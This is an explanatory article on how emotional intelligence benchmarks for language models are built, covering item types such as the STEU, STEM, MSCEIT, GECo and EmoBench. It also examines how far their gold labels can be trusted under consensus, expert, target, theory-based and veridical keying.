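# Emotional intelligence benchmarks for language models: how they are built and what their gold labels can be trusted to show

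## What do emotional intelligence benchmarks ask of a model?

Emotional intelligence benchmarks are sets of questions that test how well language models deal with people's feelings. A typical question describes a social scene, and the model has to work out what someone in it feels, why they feel it, or what would be best to say or do. Researchers compare the model's answer with a *gold label*, the answer the benchmark counts as correct. Psychologists were writing questions like these for people long before language models existed, and researchers now give models many of the same tests.

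One of the older questions comes from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), which the psychologists Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts developed in Australia. The test-taker reads, "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work," and chooses the emotion Alfonso is most likely to feel from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The gold label is relief.

Most people would probably agree with that answer, but it is harder to say what makes relief right and joy wrong, since someone whose awful boss has just left could well be joyful. MacCann and Roberts took their answer from a theory by the psychologist Ira Roseman, as Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023) explain in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*. The theory starts from *appraisals*, a person's judgements of what an event means for them. Roseman (2018), in *Functions of Anger in the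 Emotion System*, combines seven appraisals to predict seventeen emotions. Alfonso wanted the supervisor gone, which rules out regret and sadness. The supervisor has actually left, so the outcome is certain, which rules out hope. Of the two remaining options, Roseman's scheme links joy to getting more of something pleasant and relief to getting less of something unpleasant, so it predicts relief when a bad boss leaves.

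The full list of items, in the supplement *ASSESSING EI*, includes an abstract version of the question with the same five options: "An unwanted situation becomes less likely or stops altogether." The question about Alfonso adds a name and a workplace. So the label follows from the theory, given some assumptions about Alfonso that the question leaves out. If he was next in line for the supervisor's job, the departure also brings something pleasant, and the theory starts to point towards joy.

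### Emotional intelligence as an ability

The STEU tests *ability emotional intelligence*, which is skill at perceiving, understanding, using and managing emotions, measured by performance on tasks and not by self-report. These four skills are the branches of the *four-branch model*, which the psychologists John Mayer and Peter Salovey set out in 1997 and updated in Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), *The ability model of emotional intelligence*. Perceiving means telling what a face or voice expresses. Using emotions means letting them help with thinking, for instance by knowing which task suits a given mood. Understanding means knowing what causes emotions and how they blend and change, which is the skill the Alfonso question tests. Managing means steering one's own or someone else's feelings towards a useful result.

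The most widely used test of the four branches is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes its latest revision, which has twelve types of question, some of which use photographs or short videos of faces. A text-only model cannot answer those, so text benchmarks either drop the perceiving branch or test whether a model can infer a speaker's feelings from their words.

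The other way to measure emotional intelligence is to ask people about themselves. Psychologists call the result *trait* emotional intelligence. *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence* (O'Connor, Hill and colleagues, 2019) explains that a questionnaire captures how people usually behave, while an ability test captures the best they can do. The two kinds of score correlate at only about 0.20 to 0.40, according to *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System*. Mayer and colleagues distrust the questionnaires because people don't know what good reasoning about emotions would look like, so they judge their own ability by self-confidence and wishful thinking. O'Connor and colleagues still advise non-experts to start with a questionnaire, since ability tests tend to be less reliable and predict less.

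Benchmark makers can't easily take that advice, because when a language model rates itself as empathetic, the rating shows little beyond the model's ability to write about empathy. In *EmoBench*, a benchmark of 400 handwritten questions, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) set self-report aside as unsuitable for models. The field adopted the ability tests instead, but unlike self-report questionnaires, these are useless without an answer key.

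### The main types of item

The table gives an example of each main item type. The examples come from the STEU, its sister test the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), the original MSCEIT, and FACET, a benchmark that Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Name the emotion | Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves. Which of five emotions does Alfonso feel? |
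| Name the cause | Quan was surprised while talking with his wife. Which of five things happened? |
| Rate several emotions | How much happiness does this face show, from 1 (none) to 5 (high)? How much of each other emotion? |
| Choose the best action or reply | Surbhi starts a job where nobody is friendly. Which of four actions would be most effective? |
| Write a free reply | A user's husband came home late for their anniversary dinner, without a gift. Answer her. |

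The STEU and the STEM are both *situational judgement tests*, in which the test-taker reads about a situation and chooses the best or most likely of several responses. The exact wording of the question matters a good deal. The STEM's instructions tell test-takers to pick the most effective response, which may differ from what they would do themselves and from the nicest thing to do. Someone who would sulk in Surbhi's place can still get full marks by knowing that sulking doesn't help. The Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), set in the workplace, has a section on managing other people's emotions. That section asks test-takers what they would most likely do, though one of the five options still counts as correct (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025, *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*). It is unclear what that wording should mean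 for a language model, which has no job or colleagues.

Rating items allow for a character feeling several emotions at once, and EQ-Bench, a 2023 benchmark by Samuel Paech, uses this format for models. Free-reply items differ most from multiple-choice tests. In the anniversary scene, the user also mentions that her husband had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Lv and colleagues found that the Chinese model Doubao responded to this detail and named the hurt, while GPT-5 briefly acknowledged the user's feelings and moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options. A multiple-choice item would not have shown this difference, but free replies have no option to mark as correct, so someone has to judge them.

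### Why an emotional answer is hard to check

Calculation can settle whether an arithmetic benchmark's answer key is right. If the key gave 418 for 17 × 24, one careful reader could prove that the answer is 408, even if everyone else disagreed. That can hardly happen with the Alfonso question. Some people have felt joy when a bad boss left and others have felt relief, so readers can find support for either answer, and no calculation decides between them. O'Connor and colleagues name this as one of the difficulties that early test developers ran into. Mayer and colleagues accept it more or less openly. They treat the correct answers as the ones that authorities on the subject identify, whether through reference works, a panel of experts or, more controversially, the general consensus of test-takers.

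A theory such as Roseman's narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because appraisals only make an emotion more likely. Roseman cites a 2010 study by Tong in which the probability that people felt anger was 0.21 when they judged an event unfair. It rose to 0.33 when they also found the event unpleasant, and to 0.39 when they also held someone else responsible. Roseman suspects that the study left out an important appraisal, whether the person could do anything about the event, and including it might well raise the figure. Even at 0.39, anger could be the most likely emotion, in which case a gold label of "anger" would be the best available answer but wrong for most people in the situation.

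In one FACET item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, offers nothing specific and dwells on the colleague's lack of seniority. The colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The gold label is aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models answered "grievance". Lv and colleagues count this as a typical error, in which models mistake restrained resistance for passive hurt. Their reading may well be correct, but a person whose work has just been dismissed like that plausibly has a grievance too, and nothing in the scene would prove the models wrong in the way that redoing a multiplication proves a wrong product wrong.

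### What a label can claim

It also matters what a label describes. Some labels are claims about what a particular person felt. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven participants held 200 conversations with language models and recorded their own emotions along the way, together with the replies they would have preferred. If a participant reports feeling nervous, an observer who saw only irritation has missed something, however many other observers agree. People do misreport their feelings, and eleven American adults is a small sample. Still, these participants could be asked what they felt, which is not possible with Alfonso.

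The STEU's wording, "most likely to feel", makes the label a claim about people in general. In principle, a survey could test it by asking workers whose unpleasant supervisors have left how they felt. The label would be correct as long as relief was the most common answer, however many workers felt something else.

Surbhi's question is about what would work best. Of the experts consulted for the test, 83% chose making an effort to talk to people, and the other 17% chose concentrating on the work. To test that label properly, researchers would have to follow people who tried each action and see how they got on. The STEM's expert weights record what specialists expect to work, which is weaker evidence than those results would be. The preferred replies in AttuneBench don't show what works either, since people sometimes prefer a reply that does them no good.

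One of these claims can easily be true without the others. Alfonso might have been sad, perhaps because the supervisor had promised him a promotion, while most people in that office were relieved, and a friend could know both facts without knowing what to say to him. A model can also do well on one kind of question and badly on another. Lubrano and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of eleven models at predicting which of two replies a participant would prefer, and the worst at predicting participants' yes-or-no answers about the behaviour they wanted. Ten of the eleven models scored nearly the same on exact emotion labels.

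### The vocabulary of testing

A *distractor* is a wrong option in a multiple-choice item, and distractors largely determine how hard the item is. In the STEU's practice question, Clara receives a gift, and the alternatives to "happy" are angry, frightened, bored and hungry. These are easy to rule out, so a correct answer is weak evidence of emotional understanding. Alfonso's question is harder because joy is one of the distractors.

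A *human baseline* is the score of a sample of people on the same items the model answers. Schlegel and colleagues report that six language models averaged 81% on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people. The human figure comes from the studies that validated the tests. For the STEU, the sample was 200 Australian undergraduates with an average age of 21.

A test has *reliability* if it gives the same person about the same score on another day, or on another half of the items. With a model, researchers can repeat the test, and Schlegel and colleagues gave each test to each model ten times in separate conversations. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test is named after. A test can be very reliable and still have little construct validity, as a bathroom scale would if it were used to measure height. MacCann (2006), in *New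 Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, found that scores on the emotion tests STEU and STEM rose strongly with vocabulary scores among 207 psychology students, so high scores may partly reflect a good command of words.

### From labelled sentences to graded conversation

Computer scientists were working on emotion in text well before they talked about emotional intelligence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) survey the older tasks in *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models*. These include classifying texts as positive, negative or neutral, assigning finer emotion labels, and extracting the causes of emotions. Sabour and colleagues illustrate the datasets with a sentence about breaking up with a girlfriend, labelled "sad", and one about getting married soon, labelled "excited", with the wedding as the cause to be extracted. They object that a model can do well on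 such material by learning which words go with which labels.

The labels were less reliable than the simple format suggests. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes that they typically come from a majority vote among annotators. For *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), researchers had people relabel lines of dialogue and found that many lines allowed several plausible emotions.

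EmoBench and similar benchmarks moved to scenes that require the model to infer something unstated, such as how much a lost object meant to its owner. More recent work adds graded conversation, where results can be quite different. Among nine models from 2025, GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy on FACET's Chinese items but came last in the dialogue ratings. Those ratings have their own weakness, because people differ substantially in which reply they find more empathetic (*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, 2026).

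Developers and users care about the scores because people already bring their troubles to these models. Lubrano and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which about 13% of American adolescents and young adults, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had used language models for mental health advice. A developer choosing a model for such conversations would want to know how it handles a crisis. On FACET's crisis recognition items in Chinese, accuracy ranged from 34% for GLM-4.5 to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low score may come from overestimating risk rather than overlooking people in danger. Most of the models leaned towards overestimating the risk when the signals were mixed, and several overestimated it for a user who was fed up with work and looking forward to a holiday.

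## Who decides which answer is correct?

Writers of emotional intelligence tests cannot calculate what a person in a question feels, so they need another way to decide which answer is correct. The procedure that decides each item's gold label is called *keying*. Psychologists have tried five main kinds: asking the public, asking specialists, asking the person in the situation, deriving the answer from a theory, and having specialists discuss the research until they agree. The choice can change who does well, because the same answer may score high under one key and very low under another.

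### Consensus scoring

*Consensus scoring* takes the answer from a large sample of ordinary people. The simplest version counts the most popular option as correct. The developers of the MSCEIT instead gave credit equal to the share of the sample that chose an option. If 56% of the sample see moderate happiness in a face, a test-taker who gives that answer earns 0.56 points, as Mayer, Salovey and colleagues (2001) explain in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence*. SECEU, a later test for language models, also has an answer key based on a crowd's responses.

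Suppose an item describes a woman who goes quiet halfway through dinner with friends, and asks why. The sample splits 60/25/10/5 over the four options. The 60% think she is tired, while the 25% notice that she went quiet just after a joke about her job and think the joke hurt her. Even if the 25% are right, each of them scores only 0.25, the share of the sample that chose their answer, while each person who chose tiredness scores 0.60. The average in the sample is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.05², or about 0.44, so the perceptive minority scores well below average. They do no better than chance, since someone who picks blindly among the four options can also expect (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.25.

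Under consensus scoring, only someone who sides with the majority on every item can get the highest possible score. Difficult items in an arithmetic test separate excellent test-takers from good ones, but here, if most people get an item wrong, the key is wrong too, and anyone who answers correctly loses marks.

The developers still had two reasons to trust the crowd, one evolutionary and one linguistic. Charles Darwin argued that emotional expression evolved across species, and the psychologist Paul Ekman later reported that people in different cultures recognise the same facial expressions. If humans evolved to send and read these signals, most people should read them correctly, and the majority answer should usually be accurate. Mayer and colleagues recall in their account of the MSCEIT 2 that they based consensus scoring on the evolution of emotional language as well as expression. People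 have come to share many emotional meanings, such as the link between fear and threat or between anger and a blocked goal. If nearly everyone calls a feeling relief, then "relief" is the English word for it, so the majority can hardly be mistaken.

In 2001, Mayer and colleagues contrasted expertise in emotion with expertise in physics. Young children commonly believe that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and physicists can correct them because physicists study objects. On this account, specialists in emotion become experts partly by studying what a group of people thinks, and they come to know this more accurately than most of the group's members do.

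This argument works best for the meanings of words and for open expressions of feeling, and less well when someone is hiding a feeling. A fake smile is the standard example. Mayer and colleagues thought that the general public could probably tell fake smiles from real ones, though less reliably than experts. The psychologist Andrew Maul argued that only a small group of experts can do this. If Maul is right, the majority will call the fake smile happy, and the few who see through it will lose marks.

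Richard Roberts, who later helped to develop the STEU, shared a related worry with Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews. They suspected that consensus-scored tests measure conformity, when a writer or artist who finds a new way to express an emotion might be the emotionally intelligent one. Mayer and colleagues replied that people can reach the same answer as others without having conventional minds. High scorers on an IQ test also agree with each other, and a composer who consistently plays off key rarely succeeds. This is a good reply about artists, but it doesn't help the perceptive quarter at the dinner, who noticed what had happened and weren't trying to be original.

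### Expert scoring

*Expert scoring* replaces the crowd with a panel of specialists, which should help with the fake smile. For the original MSCEIT, 21 members of an international society of emotion researchers answered the questions. A test-taker earned credit equal to the share of experts who chose the same answer, so an answer chosen by 81% of them earned 0.81 points. The MSCEIT's predecessor, the Multi-Factor Emotional Intelligence Scale (MEIS), had a panel of only two, both its own authors, and the key of EQ-Bench also comes from its author.

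Mayer and colleagues pointed out that ordinary intelligence tests also depend on expert judgement. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, includes vocabulary and comprehension questions with many acceptable answers. Its developers grouped the replies and decided whether each group deserved 0, 1 or 2 points. The comparison is only partly fair, because a vocabulary panel can consult a dictionary when its members disagree. Mayer and colleagues conceded that knowledge about emotions had no reference works of comparable authority.

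An expert key is useful only if it sometimes disagrees with the consensus key. Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews calculated overall MEIS scores under each key and found that they correlated at only 0.26. Mayer and colleagues replied that the correlation was 0.48 before a further statistical transformation, and that most of the difference between the keys came from the questions about perceiving emotions. On the MSCEIT, with the 21 researchers as the expert panel and more than 2,000 test-takers, expert and consensus scores correlated at 0.98.

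Mayer and colleagues took the 0.98 correlation between expert-scored and crowd-scored totals as support for the view that emotional questions have correct answers. It also means that the experts, who were consulted because they could correct the crowd where it was wrong, made almost no difference to anyone's total.

### What happened inside the MSCEIT

A correlation between total scores can hide disagreement on individual items, so Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, compared the two keys item by item. They gave all 141 items to 729 French-speaking Belgians, who were psychology students and people the students knew. For each item, they correlated participants' scores under the expert key with their scores under the consensus key. The correlation was above 0.90 for 97 items but near zero or negative for 12, which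 means that the experts and the public had chosen different answers on those 12.

Fiori and colleagues then used item response theory, which places people's ability and items' difficulty on the same scale, to check whether the people who chose the experts' answers had the most ability. Test-takers rated most items from 1 to 5. The researchers gave two points for the rating that most experts chose, one for a rating next to it and none for the rest. If the answer key is good and the item is hard enough, the two-point answer should be most common among the ablest people. The researchers report that most items did not show this pattern, and that in several cases the experts' preferred answer was not associated with the highest ability.

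The study estimated each person's ability from the same expert-keyed answers and had no separate measure of emotional skill. The result therefore shows that agreeing with the experts on one item was often a poor guide to agreeing with them on the others, but it does not prove that the experts were wrong. The items were also easy enough that people of average and high ability tended to give the same answers, which gave the model little basis for telling them apart.

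The test worked best for people more than one standard deviation below the average, roughly the bottom sixth. Fiori and colleagues therefore thought it suitable for clinical groups with low emotional intelligence, but not for telling average people from gifted ones. They suspected that the developers had raised the agreement between the keys from 0.26 to 0.98 at the expense of the items' quality. That is plausible, because experts and the public agree most easily on questions that nearly everyone can answer. In the section on faces, for example, the most common response on 15 of the 20 items was that the emotion was absent, so people often scored highest by giving that answer. Fiori and colleagues recommended choosing items on which experts and the public partly disagree.

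### The STEM's smaller panels

The STEM also relies on experts. MacCann used two panels, one of twelve and one of six, which included emotion researchers, psychologists, therapists and life coaches. On Surbhi's question, 83% favoured talking to people and 17% favoured concentrating on the work, which could be ten experts against two or five against one. On a panel of six, one expert changing their answer would shift the result by 17 percentage points.

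Researchers also turn the votes into scores in different ways. *Emotional intelligence and emotion information processing* describes a short version of the STEM that gives each answer a weight derived from the experts' ratings. Under this scoring, someone who tells Surbhi to concentrate on the work would earn a little credit. Schlegel and colleagues, who gave the full test to language models, marked each answer right or wrong, so the same advice earned nothing.

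A panel may also share a bias. In a sample of 181 psychology students, women scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than men on the STEM. MacCann tested whether this was because the key reflected the preferences of a largely female panel by calculating the scores from male and female experts separately, and the difference remained. But the men and women on the panel could still share a professional outlook, such as a therapist's faith in talking things over, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it.

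### Target scoring

*Target scoring* compares the test-taker's answer with what the person in the situation reports feeling. In early work on the MEIS, the people whose faces appeared in the test said how they had felt. If the woman at the dinner says that the joke hurt her, the perceptive 25% get full marks and the 60% get none. Of the five methods, this one is based most directly on an actual feeling, and it can show that a whole panel of experts was wrong about a particular occasion.

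Mayer and colleagues list target scoring, which treats the answer of the person feeling the emotion as correct, as a discarded approach. One reason is that this person can answer only some emotional questions. A woman can say that she felt hurt, but she has no special authority on whether an apology would have worked better than a change of subject, or on how frustration usually turns into anger. This is a serious problem for any test that covers understanding and managing emotions as well as perceiving them.

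The other reason was that some people react unusually. A real Alfonso might report guilt, and a test-taker who understands very well how people generally feel would then lose a point for saying relief. For a question about what people would most likely feel, the typical answers in a survey of many workers would outnumber the unusual ones. But this would be expensive, since each one-sentence question would need its own survey.

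The recognition section of the GECo contains 42 short video clips in which actors express fourteen emotions, and test-takers have to name the emotion expressed in each clip, according to the University of Geneva's *The Geneva Emotional COmpetence Test Manual v1.0*. An actor can express despair convincingly without feeling it, so a correct answer shows skill at recognizing acted emotions. It doesn't show whether the same skill works on people who are trying to look cheerful.

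### Theory-based scoring

The STEU's answer for Alfonso comes from Roseman's appraisal theory, and so do the questions. MacCann turned the theory's descriptions of what produces each emotion into situations. She wanted standards she could put into words, because a score based on group judgement shows only that the test-taker agrees with the group. Someone who gets Alfonso's question wrong can at least look up the reason in the theory.

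Reviewers sometimes confuse how the two Australian tests are scored. *QEPro* (Haag, Bellinghausen and Jilinskaya-Pandey, 2021), which presents a test for French-speaking managers, describes the STEM as theory-based and the STEU as scored by experts and consensus. By MacCann's own account, the STEU's answer key comes from theory and the STEM's from experts, although she also made an alternative key for the STEM from research on how people cope with difficulties.

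Differences between theories of emotion carry over into the tests. The GECo's section on understanding emotions uses another appraisal theory, the Component Process Model, in which people evaluate an event by somewhat different criteria than in Roseman's theory. Mortillaro and Schlegel note that this directly affects how developers write the scenarios. A test-taker who does well on one test and badly on the other may have understood one theory's distinctions better than the other's.

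The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) uses longer scenes of 100 to 140 words, in which a character feels two emotions together or in succession. Its answer key is based on patterns of cues that researchers derived from theory and data, including the character's judgement of the event, bodily changes and what the character feels like doing. In Schlegel and colleagues' sample item, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band, her heart beats faster and she wishes the moment would last forever. The options include "happiness and pleasure" and "joy and happiness". Few people would distinguish between these in conversation, and a reader who doesn't know the cue patterns might reasonably choose either.

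The answer key for the GECo's section on regulating one's own emotions is based on a theory that divides thoughts into helpful kinds, such as accepting a situation or putting it into perspective, and unhelpful kinds, such as brooding and self-blame. Each of the 28 scenes comes with two thoughts of each kind, and the test-taker chooses two and earns half a point for each helpful one. In one scene, a boss complains that you neglected your other projects while finishing an important one, and one option is to think that you should have been better organised. This looks like self-blame, so it is probably keyed as unhelpful. But if you really were badly organised, it may be the most useful thought on the list, and a key that sorts thoughts by type can't easily account for whether they are true.

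### A key that makes no strategy a safe bet

The GECo's section on managing other people's emotions draws on a theory of conflict management by the psychologist Kenneth Thomas, and experts checked the key as well. The theory distinguishes five strategies by how far people press their own interests and how far they serve the other person's:

| Strategy | Own interests | Other person's interests |
|---|---|---|
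| Avoiding | low | low |
| Accommodating | low | high |
| Competing | high | low |
| Compromising | medium | medium |
| Collaborating | high | high |

The theory specifies when each strategy is appropriate, and the developers made each one the correct answer in four of the twenty items. Someone who always chooses to compromise scores 4 out of 20, the same as the average score from guessing at random among the five options. To score higher, the test-taker has to notice how the situations differ.

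*Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities in Conflict Management* (Völker, Schlegel and Mortillaro, 2025) gives an example. A colleague you like tells you, in tears, that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. The correct answer is to listen until he has calmed down a bit, at the risk of arriving late. This counts as compromising, because it responds to his distress and still respects the meeting. Cancelling the meeting and taking him for coffee counts as accommodating and scores no points. But the scenario leaves out how much the meeting matters. If it could easily wait until the afternoon, taking him for coffee looks like at least as good an answer.

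Test-takers spread their choices less evenly than the key does. Among 1,104 people, mostly students, the average person chose compromising 5.3 times and competing 2.9 times, and got about half of the twenty items right. On the four items where accommodating was correct, they chose it 1.7 times on average, so a consensus key might have given different answers for some of them. An advantage of theory-based scoring is that the test can include questions most people get wrong, because the correct answer doesn't depend on popularity. But a mistaken theory also produces questions that most people "get wrong", and the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart.

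Mayer and colleagues make much the same objection to the STEU. Not everyone will agree that the chosen theory is the best, and even good psychological theories fit the evidence imperfectly, so an answer key that faithfully follows one theory will mark some correct answers as wrong. The anger figures Roseman cites suggest how poorly a theory can fit the evidence.

The best defence of a theory-based key is that researchers can find out where it is wrong. Haag and colleagues quote Schlegel and Mortillaro's (2019) expectation, in *The Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo)*, that people with more ability should choose the keyed answer more often. If they don't, something is wrong with the item or the theory. Likewise, if a survey found that most workers in Alfonso's position felt joy, MacCann could identify the assumption that had failed, perhaps that people treat a boss's departure as the end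 of something bad rather than the start of something good. Consensus scoring can't be checked this way because it defines the majority answer as correct.

A weakness of the reply is that researchers must first identify the more able people. If they use the same test to do so, they are partly checking the key against itself, as with the ability estimates for the Belgian sample. If they use another emotional intelligence test, they depend on that test's key instead. Reports from people in the situation, or records of how real conflicts turned out, would be a better check. Until someone collects them, a theory-based key has the merit of being open to correction, but it hasn't been shown to be correct.

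### Veridical scoring

*Veridical scoring* combines expert judgement with published research, and Mayer and colleagues, who developed the MSCEIT 2, consider it the best method. Members of earlier expert panels had answered the questions individually, and the developers counted their votes. For the MSCEIT 2, they recruited eight psychologists with research records in the field, who worked in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. For each of the test's four branches, the psychologists received a manual of 12 to 22 pages summarising the relevant studies.

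The experts consulted the manuals and marked every option of the 159 initial items as worth full, partial or no credit. They discussed the items they disagreed on, and four of them met in person. They could raise other ways a test-taker might read a question and listen to each other before settling on a group judgement. After a pilot study with 523 people, the research team referred eight doubtful items back to the panel, which recommended removing six.

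Removing disputed items can raise the share of correct labels in a key without correcting any label. If 10 labels in a 100-item test are wrong and a panel disputes exactly those 10, removing those items raises the share of correct labels from 90% to 100%, but the test no longer covers the questions the experts couldn't settle. Discussion and manuals, by contrast, can correct labels, because an expert who had forgotten a study can look it up and change their answer.

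The panel removed only six of the MSCEIT 2's 159 items, less than 4%, so anything the new procedure added must have come mainly from the manuals and the discussion. The small number of removals could mean that emotional questions are less controversial than critics suppose. It could also mean that the developers wrote uncontroversial questions in the first place, or that members of a friendly panel persuaded each other to agree.

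The later cuts were larger, and the developers made most of them on statistical grounds. They went from 153 items to 111 mainly by dropping those with little connection to the test's overall score, and then to 83 by removing items that were too easy, lengthened the test or seemed unfair to some groups, among other reasons. An item with little connection to the overall score may have a bad key, or it may be a fake-smile item, whose correct answer most people miss even when they do well on everything else. The statistics can't distinguish the two. The developers also changed part of the key. The questions based on short videos were too easy, so they withdrew the partial credit that the experts had given to some answers and counted those answers as wrong.

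A panel can also agree on a wrong answer if all its members share the same mistake. In 2001, Mayer and colleagues used the question of why Billy beat up Bobby, an example that counts against their later method. Early psychological theories held that bullies are unhappy with themselves, and most laypeople would probably still say so. Later evidence suggested that bullies tend to think rather well of themselves. A panel using manuals that taught the early theories could have agreed that Billy was unhappy with himself, and the item would have stayed in the test with the wrong label.

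The new key also did not fix the old test's imprecision at high scores. On the MSCEIT 2, where the average is 100, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way for someone who scores 130, compared with about 9 for someone who scores 85. Mayer and colleagues had tried to make the precision more even, and they suggest that the pattern may be typical of tests about people. One possible reason is that experts agree least on the questions that only the most perceptive people can answer.

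When 221 people took both versions, their overall scores correlated at 0.69 after statistical corrections. Almost all the questions had changed along with the key, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the new key. In the section on understanding emotions, which kept a fairly similar format, the correlation was 0.93, so the new procedure and items put people in nearly the same order on questions like those. This doesn't show that the top-scoring answers in both keys are true, because two keys can rank people alike while sharing the same errors.

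### What each kind of key supports

Schlegel and colleagues gave language models five tests. Experts set the answer key for one of them, the STEM, and the other four keys rest wholly or mainly on theory. A model's score therefore measures how far it agrees with particular specialists and theories. The table shows the claim that each kind of key can support and the evidence that a stronger claim would need.

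| Keying | What a gold label can claim | What would justify a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Most people in this sample gave this answer. | Evidence that the majority reads such situations correctly |
| Expert | Most of this panel preferred this answer. | Evidence that the feelings or results the panel expected really occur |
| Target | This person reported this feeling. | Signs that the report was accurate, or similar reports from many people |
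| Theory-based | This theory predicts this emotion, or recommends this response. | Surveys of people in the situation, or records of what worked |
| Veridical | Specialists who consulted the research accepted this answer. | New studies of the same situation, including cases the panel removed |

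## How are the scenarios and answer options written?

The correct answer has to be one of the options someone has written, and even a careful panel will struggle to choose it if the scenario leaves out something that matters. EmoBench is a good example to follow because Sabour and colleagues describe most of the steps from the first plan to the final score. Half of its 400 questions test *emotional understanding*, which means saying what someone feels and why. The other half test *emotional application*, which means choosing what to do or say.

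### From a plan to a scene

Sabour and colleagues began by listing the ways in which a feeling can be hard to work out, and grouped them into four categories:

- **Complex emotions** are feelings that mix, change during the scene or show themselves oddly. One example is a man who laughs hysterically when he drops his ice cream at the end of a terrible day.
- **Personal beliefs and experiences** include culture, character and sentimental value. Losing a T-shirt hurts more if it was a gift from a lost relative than if it was on its way to the bin.
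- **Emotional cues** are signs such as a sigh or a red face.
- **Perspective taking** involves people who lack a fact that the reader has, such as someone who criticises a painting without knowing that their brother painted it.

The 200 application questions vary in three ways: the relationship is personal or social, the problem is one's own or somebody else's, and the answer is either an action or something to say. Each of the eight combinations has 25 questions.

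The researchers then asked GPT-4 to write scenes from these descriptions, but the drafts stated the emotions and their causes. If a scene says that Tom was devastated because he had lost his grandfather's watch, a model can copy both answers from the text. Sabour and colleagues therefore took only topics from the drafts and wrote the scenes themselves. They concede that the drafts may still have biased the benchmark.

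For the understanding questions, each writer invented a scene, decided what each person in it felt and why, and added wrong options. A colleague then translated the result between English and Chinese, and two more helped review it. The team wrote 121 scenes with one to three people in each. For each person whose feelings are tested, there is one question about the emotion and one about its cause. Each pair of questions counts as one item, for a total of 200.

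EmoBench's emotion names come mainly from psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel, which has eight basic emotions that vary in strength and blend into others. Later papers disagree about how much theory this gives the benchmark. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) counts psychological grounding among EmoBench's main strengths, while *NICE* (2026), which presents a social intelligence benchmark, lists EmoBench as not guided by a framework. Plutchik's theory did supply the categories and vocabulary. But unlike Roseman's appraisal theory, which the STEU uses, it doesn't predict which emotion an event will produce, so EmoBench's gold labels rest on its creators' own reading of each scene.

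### Two published items

In one item, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because he believes it stands for "full", and the narrator has just received an F on a hard test. The options, which Sabour and colleagues published in shortened form, are disappointment, nervousness, pride and sadness. The gold label is pride, but models generally answered disappointment, on the grounds that the narrator had failed.

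This item mostly tests careful reading. The distractors catch a model that relies on common associations, since an F nearly always means failure and failure usually disappoints people. But a reader who has understood the teacher's odd rule only needs to know that a top mark feels good. Pride is the only pleasant option, so the reader doesn't have to tell it apart from joy or relief.

The other item is about Susan, who has been turned down for one job after another. Today she gets an offer and starts crying. Her mother walks in, sees her in tears and runs to hug her. The options for the mother's feeling are relief, nervousness, anger and delight. Models generally chose delight, because Susan had finally found a job. Sabour and colleagues point out that the mother has just walked in and wouldn't know about the offer, so nervousness is the sensible answer.

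The mother would feel relief and delight if she knew what the reader knows, so these distractors test whether a model can separate her knowledge from the reader's. That is closer to emotional skill, since people often misjudge each other's feelings in this way. But the hard step is still working out who knows what. "Nervousness" is also an odd word for what a parent feels when she finds her daughter in tears, and "worry" isn't among the published options.

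The wording of EmoBench's standard prompt is also a problem, because it asks which emotion the person would "ultimately" feel. Susan will presumably tell her mother about the job soon, and her mother will then be delighted. A model that answered "delight" may have failed to account for what the mother didn't know, or it may have interpreted "ultimately" to include her reaction after hearing the news. The published scene is a summary, and the full version might rule out the second interpretation.

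Control questions could help distinguish misreading a scene from misunderstanding the emotions in it. A researcher could ask whether F is a good mark in this class, or whether the mother has heard about the job offer. A model that gets the control question right but the emotion wrong probably has a weakness related to emotions, while one that gets both wrong has misread the scene. EmoBench's cause question partly serves this purpose, because if a model attributes the mother's delight to the job offer, researchers can see where it went wrong.

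### What the wrong options test

Some of EmoBench's items demand more knowledge of feelings. In the example that Sabour and colleagues gave their human participants, the narrator and James have been best friends for over a decade, and both work hard to become employee of the year, but James wins. Each of the six options pairs two emotions, and the correct answer is disappointment and admiration. Several distractors are half right, such as disappointment and remorse, or admiration and pride. To answer correctly, a reader has to accept that people can feel sorry for themselves and admire a friend at the same time.

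The cause question for the same scene has a more doubtful key. According to the printed answer, the narrator feels not good enough to have won, but cares about James and believes he worked hard. Another option differs only in its first half, which says the narrator is upset that James won instead. Nothing in the scene favours self-doubt over ordinary disappointment at losing. A reader who understands the narrator well could still choose the wrong cause, and would then get no credit for the correct emotion, because both answers must be right to earn the point.

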